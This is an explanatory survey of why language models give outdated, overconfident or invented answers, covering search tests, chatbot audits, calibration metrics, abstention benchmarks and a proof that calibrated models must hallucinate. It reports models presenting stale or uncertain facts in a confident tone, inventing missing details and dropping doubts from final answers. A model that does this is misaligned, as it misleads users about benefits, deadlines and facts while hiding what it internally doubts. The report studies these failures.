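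Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so these figures don't prove that reading prevents errors. A direct test on 50 sports claims gives stronger evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page itself, it accepted the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening any page. When it was given the page, it never accepted the claim. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. Most of these errors came from answering without reading the page, but Qwen3-8B still made half as many when the page was supplied.

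To study the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues examined three models as they named a footballer's club. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which club each layer favoured. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it at the end. When Gemma answered wrongly, the old club led throughout.

The prompt stated the old club as a known fact, so the model may have chosen it over the club on the page because of the prompt, its memory, or both. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

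Models from several families failed, and on some of the same questions. For seven of nine types of failure, prompts that Luna had failed when using its own search were more likely to produce failures in the controlled test. A control comparison showed no such link.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on harder questions about changing facts. The questions often require combining information from several pages. The table gives the best result with search from each of six model families, at high reasoning effort.

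| Model (developer) | Correct without search, % | Correct with search, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 25.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai) | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 15.3 | 17.4 |

Search helped every model, but the gains ranged from 2 points to more than 30. Experts had refined some of the questions until leading models failed them, so the scores understate how well these models do on everyday requests.

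To find out why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, Hu and colleagues reran each failed question with only the pages that contained the answer. If the model still failed, it had misread the evidence. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back, and if it then failed, those results had misled it. Conflicting pages were the main cause of failure, ahead of not finding the right page.

Walters and colleagues, by contrast, removed most errors in two of three models just by supplying the relevant page. The questions probably explain the difference. A footballer's club is in the first line of his Wikipedia page, whereas many of Hu and colleagues' questions require a model to reconcile pages that disagree. Reference answers also go out of date: when Hu and colleagues checked them for mistakes, 86% of the mistakes they found were due to facts or supporting pages that had changed.

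### Full Fact's audit of five chatbots

The most detailed evidence from everyday questions comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. If no day was missed, they gave about 7,700 answers in total.

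Full Fact's staff judged the answers by hand on five criteria:

- Factuality: whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be stale.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
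- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics.

The errors included several outdated facts. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The change was very recent, so a chatbot would probably have needed a search or an updated instruction to get it right. TRT Haber attributes this mistake to DeepSeek alone.

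Several chatbots gave the weekly asylum payment as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In some answers, Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current. The new rate had been public for more than a year by then, so a training cutoff is a weaker explanation for this error than for the one about the prime minister. A plausible explanation is that more pages give the old rate than the new one.

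Other answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they gave 2022, the year of its previous title. Asking again might have corrected the mistake, as it might a random slip, but the wrong answer was always one that had once been correct. This suggests that the chatbots sometimes looked up or recalled the newer fact and sometimes did not.

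Some of the errors had causes other than outdated information. Several chatbots gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, and one gave an incoherent answer. On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. Most of the other chatbots' answers were correct.

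Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the models gave current and outdated answers in the same confident tone. He called on the companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. OpenAI replied that factual accuracy was a main focus and that newer models continued to reduce errors.

The audit shows that chatbots still gave users outdated answers in 2026, but 22 mostly British questions are not enough to determine which chatbot is most up to date. DeepSeek named the wrong prime minister on one day, which is weak evidence of how often it is wrong.

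An earlier trial by Full Fact found 39 major errors in its first five months, from February 2026. Most involved fake or mislabelled images rather than old information, but in one case three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook footage of a September 2025 march in London for footage of a march in May 2026. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience. These are reasonable objections to the error count, because a consumer product may use a newer model and different search tools.

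In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* put five questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with search switched on. All three correctly answered the questions about that summer's World Cup winner and what was new in Apple's Siri. Only Claude missed the questions about the latest iPhone and a new Google Home feature. Claude and Gemini failed to name Anthropic's newest flagship model, which ChatGPT got right. The test was informal and too small to rank the products, but Claude's mistake about its own model family illustrates how little information a model may have about anything released after its training, including itself.

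### Outdated code

Software libraries, the collections of ready-made functions that programmers build on, also change over time. Their developers first mark an old function as deprecated, meaning it still works but programmers should stop using it, and may later remove it. Pandas, a popular Python library for tables, had an "append" function for adding rows until version 2.0 removed it in 2023. Years of tutorials still use it, so a model trained on them may write code that calls "append" and stops with an error on a current installation.

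*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that every model it evaluated had problems with deprecated functions when completing code. The surrounding code affected the result, which makes sense for a text predictor, because an old function is more likely to come next in a file written in an old style. The paper proposed two simple fixes as a baseline for later work.

Programmers who maintain older systems can have the opposite problem, since the newest function may not exist in the version they use. *GitChameleon* (2024) tests whether models can write code for a specified library version. It has 116 Python problems, mostly for versions from 2021 to 2023, and runs each answer to see whether it works. The models had seen these versions in training, so their failures don't come from a training cutoff and may come from mixing up versions.

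*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write new code for a specified, often older, library version, and runs the code to check it. The paper compares this test with others that instead have models update existing Python or Java code to a newer version, and with one on repairing Rust code. Researchers have therefore tested for this problem in at least three programming languages.

An agent that runs its own code can detect outdated knowledge more easily than a chatbot that answers questions about prime ministers. If the agent calls a removed function, it gets an error message, which shows that its knowledge is out of date and often where to look. A deprecated function is harder to catch because the program still works, and the only sign may be a warning that goes unread. A test that checks only the program's result will also miss it.

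### What search and explicit dates repair

Search corrects many of the models' errors about simple facts that have changed. In a controlled test by Walters and colleagues, models with search were 27 to 42 points more accurate, depending on the model, at judging whether a claim was still true. Leaving aside the plain questions they declined, the models answered between 85.8% and 95.4% correctly with search. Luna answered 23.3% correctly without it.

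Supplying dates helps at several stages. The operator can put today's date in the instructions so the model doesn't have to guess it. The model, or software around it, can add a date to the query. SmartBook, a system described in the survey on attribution techniques, adds keywords that limit results to recent sources, such as those from the past two weeks. A document can also carry a note of when it stopped being valid. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, such notes helped the larger models in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, so smaller models may need another remedy.

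Repeating the question also helps a little. In a long search, the question comes first and a growing number of pages follow it. Walters and colleagues restated the full prompt each time a model opened a page, and this corrected 41 of 157 failed checks. In each check, the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts.

A model that always trusts the newest page can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that this rule works on almost every question in two existing tests, because nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one. They built a harder test on which it often fails. In one example, about the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys, an outdated page lists two sound engineers as tied with four wins each. A newer page names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which answers a different question. An unreliable site may also republish the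 old claim under a 2026 date.

Sometimes the older version of a text is the right one, since a dispute over a contract from 2019 may depend on the law as it stood then. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Cymbler and colleagues in which a search limited to current texts returned the wrong version of a provision. It also cites a study by Prior and colleagues in which models had to reconstruct a statute from its amendments. The text they produced was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. To answer questions like these, a model needs the period in which each version applied and the date the user is asking about.

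## How models hide their uncertainty

Full Fact has complained that chatbots give outdated answers in the same confident tone as current ones. Other wrong answers also usually sound like right ones, so readers can't identify them from the wording, even when signals inside the model indicated that the answer was doubtful.

Researchers compare a model's stated confidence with its internal signal and with reader confidence. The internal signal is anything inside the model that differs between answers likely to be right and answers likely to be wrong. Reader confidence is how sure a person is, after reading the answer, that it is correct. For example, a model's internal signal might give a 55% chance that the last train leaves at 23:40. If the model writes "The last train leaves at 23:40", a traveller who reads this might be 95% sure of it.

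A model hides its uncertainty when its internal signal of confidence is lower than the confidence it states or the confidence its reader has in the answer. "Hides" does not imply that the model intends to mislead. If the internal signal, the stated confidence and the reader's confidence are all 95%, the model has hidden nothing, even if its answer is wrong.

### How researchers measure internal signals

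One internal signal of a model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to its own answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to 1. Free-text answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. For these, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

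AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o reached 0.75 to 0.78, so their probabilities were a useful but imperfect guide to whether an answer was right.

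Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, so its entropy was ln 3, or about 1.1, the maximum for three answers. Three identical dates would have given 0. The method needs only the answers, so it works on commercial chatbots, but it misses errors that recur. A chatbot that names the former prime minister every time also has an entropy of 0.

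A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. It might predict whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models answer questions despite internal signs that they can't. The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi). Some questions were answerable, while others had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary facts.

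The researchers took a model's scores for the first token of its reply, separated the tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" from all the others, and calculated

margin = highest score among answering tokens − highest score among abstaining tokens.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. They also leaned towards abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions, so these small models were poor at deciding when to answer, rather than simply answering too often.

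Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible for a model's decision to answer or abstain by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and training the gates to improve that decision. They then added pressure to open or close every gate and noted which ones resisted. A median of 5.2% of components had gates that resisted, and these components form the circuit. Components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Even when a model eventually abstained, the running total of the components' contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through its layers.

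The later, abstaining components were often too weak to reverse the earlier, answering ones. When the researchers multiplied the output of the answering components by 10, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared. When they multiplied the output of the abstaining components by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. However, removing the answering components made the models answer more often, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. These components evidently also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

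A small classifier that read the circuit's components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for both the margin and a similar classifier that read the same number of components from outside the circuit. The circuit classifier learned from labelled examples, which gave it help the models did not have, but it also improved decisions on two datasets it had not trained on. This is good evidence that the models contained useful information that their answers did not reflect. The evidence covers only unanswerable questions, and a model that confidently recalls an old ticket price may contain no sign that the price is out of date.

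*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models did not abstain from answering unsolvable problems, even though they internally distinguished them from solvable ones.

### Two ways to score stated confidence

Many commercial services withhold token probabilities and activations, so comparisons of leading models usually rely on the confidence levels that models give when asked. Researchers evaluate these levels mainly with the Brier score and the expected calibration error.

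The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²,

where n is the number of answers, p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the long run, a model gets its best score by stating the probability it actually has.

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence. For each group, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

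Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

The Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. The gaps are 10 points in the upper group (90% against 80%) and 20 points in the lower (60% against 40%), so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

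Calibration error can improve while the Brier score gets worse. The model got six of ten answers right, so if it had stated 60% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been 0. But its Brier score would have risen to 0.24, and a user would have had no way to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

### Models that have to give a number

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

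The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. This score is a(1 − a), where a is that accuracy.

| | Correct, % | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
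| Human tester | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores 0.002 lower (better) than the human tester's, a smaller difference than the variation in their scores between runs. They also answered more questions correctly, which lowers a Brier score. The tester had the lowest calibration error and improved the most over giving every answer the same confidence, so the result does not show that the models judged their own answers better than a person would. A single tester is also weak evidence about people in general.

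Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the leading models tended to give their confidence as 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, although they were right considerably more often. Underconfidence can waste users' time on unnecessary checks, but it is usually less harmful than overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave its confidence as either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

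Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Models with middling accuracy have trouble beating that baseline, because a model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% confidence scores 0.21 despite being perfectly calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as that, but Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by always stating its average accuracy.

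Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five companies on six sets of questions, with their main analyses fixed in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

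One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and the chance that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. For estimates within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. People show the same overconfidence. A likely reason is that harder questions reduce accuracy more than they reduce confidence.

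### A hundred open conjectures

The most extreme overconfidence came from a strong model on very hard problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model gave a probability for each and then tried to resolve them all. The researchers excluded 13, mainly because earlier work had settled them or their wording was faulty.

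For the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs or counterexamples that the proof checker Lean verified. Its Brier score was 0.351 and its calibration error 0.513. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.09.

The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of them, counting ties as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on how high they are. The ten invented answers above have almost the same AUROC, 0.71, but less than a third of the calibration error.

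A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. It solved only nine problems in total, and five of those came from two groups of related problems, so its true ability to rank problems could be considerably better or worse.

The model's choice of problems probably widened the gap between forecast and result, because a forecaster that keeps only the problems with high estimates will keep many it has overrated. The study therefore does not show how well the model would have judged conjectures someone else had picked.

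### Questions that have no answer

Asking a model for a probability prompts it to account for the chance that it is wrong. Most users never ask for one, so the model has to state its uncertainty on its own.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out an essential detail. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. The benchmark counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a caveat or a request for the missing detail.

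Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions about things nobody knows and almost never on one set of medical questions. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

Reasoning training made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. On maths problems with everything but the final question removed, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Sometimes their written reasoning included doubts that were left out of the final answer, so someone who read only the answer would not see them.

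On LifeEval, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. This seems to conflict with the AbstentionBench results, but the two benchmarks test different things. LifeEval asks for a probability, which reasoning can help work out, while AbstentionBench asks a question without telling the model that no answer is possible.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The small model that graded the answers agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Newer evidence is mixed. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to respond 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Wider use of web search may explain part of the drop, since a chatbot that can look something up has less reason to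 decline.

Models can express more of their uncertainty than they do by default. The leading models in ConfidenceBench recognised unknowable questions when they had to give a number, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system instruction increased abstention.

### Confident answers about public services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting where a wrong answer can cost someone money. The researchers, led by the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the UK government's website. They tested 11 models on 7,355 of the questions, except OpenAI's four ChatGPT models, which they tested on a sample of 500.

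Without worked examples in the prompt, the models abstained on between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. The software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so most of these rates are indistinguishable from zero. Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a fully informed model would never have needed to abstain, but these models hardly ever abstained on the questions they got wrong. The researchers counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, so the rates do not measure how often models added a caution.

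Most answers were good. On a 0-to-1 scale for matching the official facts, GPT-5.2's median score was 0.96, but a minority of very low scores pulled its mean down to 0.81. In examples published by the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B falsely stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, and Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. Someone used to getting good answers would have had little reason to doubt either claim.

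The models' answers were also much longer than the reference answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more separate claims per answer, and even the briefest model made about five more.

### How explanations raise readers' trust

Extra text affects how much people believe an answer. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Chance is 0.5, so the readers' advantage over chance was less than half the models'.

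Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low internal confidence. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers who knew them from easier questions would have expected higher accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models' answers included thephrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted answers less when the wording expressed more doubt. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

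To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately, the researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Readers' confidence became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the correct one. The models are now old, but readers' response to length and wording has probably changed less than the models have.

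Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. In the CitizenQuery tests, worked examples led six models to write shorter answers, and five of the six became less accurate.

### Polished answers to news questions

Good sources can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the results of putting 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 30% of the responses contained a factual error. Claude had the strongest sources on average, yet 41% of its responses contained a false claim. Many of the finance errors were precise figures that were slightly wrong, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

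In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI said that the chatbot answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and that model agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time, so some of the errors may be grading mistakes.

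Polished answers may contain errors more often simply because they tend to be longer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has about a 40% chance. The individual claims in polished answers could therefore be as reliable as any others, but a reader would still be wrong to treat polish as a sign that the whole answer is correct.

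Even a short answer can contain a serious error. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a later Forum AI study in which Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot, a week too late. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in a separate audit of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Anthropic objected that part of the audit used a developer channel without some of Claude's safeguards. The auditors replied that their comparison with the website gave similar results. A wrong deadline looks as exact as the right one, so a voter would have to check elsewhere to notice the error.

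### Failures that users do not report

User complaints and corrections, which companies often use to find out where their products fail, miss many failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a Claude model to label 168,563 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and checked samples by hand. The assistant failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 of the conversations, and in 78% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

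That figure overstates how often people overlook errors, because in 63.5% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one message and had no opportunity to object. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of noticing 54.7% of the failures. This is a better estimate, but some of those users may have noticed the error and left without comment.

In one common failure, called the confidence trap, the assistant presents false or uncertain information as settled. The label for false confidence applied to 10.6% of all the conversations, including some that otherwise went well. Such answers often cited real-sounding sources and gave specific details.

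The conversations come from GPT-4, so the rates should not be applied to current models. Potts and Sudhof used a newer Claude model to review about 1,000 of the failures, and it labeled 94% as involving problems likely to persist in a more capable model. That is one model's prediction, and testing it directly would require recent conversations.

Users objected to failures unusually often in software development, where running the code can expose a mistake. Someone who asks about a benefit or a birth certificate may not discover a mistake in the answer until much later.

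## How text prediction and accuracy scores lead models to guess

A model that says it is unsure lets the user know to check its answer. The best-known explanation of why models guess instead comes from Kalai and colleagues, who posted a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is a professor at Georgia Tech.

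Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, a model that learns to predict text will make up some facts, even if everything in its training data is true. Second, post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but developers judge models mainly by tests that give no credit for that answer. Kalai and colleagues prove the mathematical claims in both parts, but the second part also depends on the unproven claim that companies train models to do well on those tests.

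### Is this output valid?

The proof compares writing a text with an easier task, judging whether a finished text is valid. It covers only plausible texts, each either valid or an error. For a question about someone's birthday, the correct date and "I don't know" are both valid, and a wrong date is an error.

Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to any text. Its answer counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise.

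The main result links the model's performance on this test to what it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- V/E is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. A question about a birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005.
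- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts with a probability above 1/E and how often those same texts occur in the training data.

When the model answers many different questions, the same formula holds with the largest V and the smallest E of any question.

The factor of 2 comes from treating two kinds of mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it writes that error with probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. Mistakes of this kind therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

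The model may also label valid texts as errors. Suppose those texts make up 10% of the training data, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also writes texts with such low probabilities about 10% of the time. Only V of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the model writes them at most V/E of the time. The rest of the 10% is errors.

For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data and, for now, that the model can't answer "I don't know." With no information, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date as an error. This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to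 two decimal places.

The formula also covers other causes of error. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Letter counting is harder for a model that processes text as tokens, and Kalai and colleagues classify it as a case of a poor model rather than missing facts. Their extreme example is an old type of program that predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the program makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the program must be wrong at least half the time.

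### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has had no chance to learn, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If someone removes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday no longer appears in the data. A new question from the same source will therefore be about a missing birthday roughly 20% of the time. A calibrated model that names a date will almost always get those questions wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of all birthday questions.

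The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. In the *Nature* version, the exact bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question, N is the number of examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%.

The third term is large unless N is very large. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no minimum. The claim that a model will err on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore approximately right only for very large collections of facts.

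In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that does about as well as the bound allows. It memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training data, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This shows why adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data isn't a full solution. Text prediction teaches a model how often people decline to answer a question, which can differ from how often the model lacks the answer.

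Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations and found that hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. The simulations are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they cannot show what share of a commercial model's errors it causes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that if a model is well enough calibrated, its hallucination rate can be estimated from simple counts in its training data. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most companies keep their training data private.

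The bound also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Models often invent references to books and articles, yet most real publications appear many times, on authors' websites, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The proof also doesn't cover outdated answers, because it assumes that the training data contain no false statements. A model that names PayPal's former chief executive is repeating outdated training data rather than guessing.

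The proof also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails. More errors seem likely for unusual questions, but people who ask mostly about celebrities would probably see fewer.

### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The bound implies that a model will make errors only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model writes high-probability texts more often than they occur in the training data, scaling those probabilities down improves its predictions, so training pushes it to do that. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model with rewards, made it less so. Those measurements concern a related kind of calibration,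 so they support the assumption that δ is small but don't test it directly.

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. In the birthday example, it still fails half the validity test, but its reply never appears in the training data, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The mathematics therefore allows such a model, even though it is useless and predicts text very badly. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

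δ compares the probabilities a model assigns to texts with how often those texts occur in the training data. This is easy to confuse with the usual meaning of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that admits doubt whenever it is unsure can be well calibrated in the usual sense and still have a large δ.

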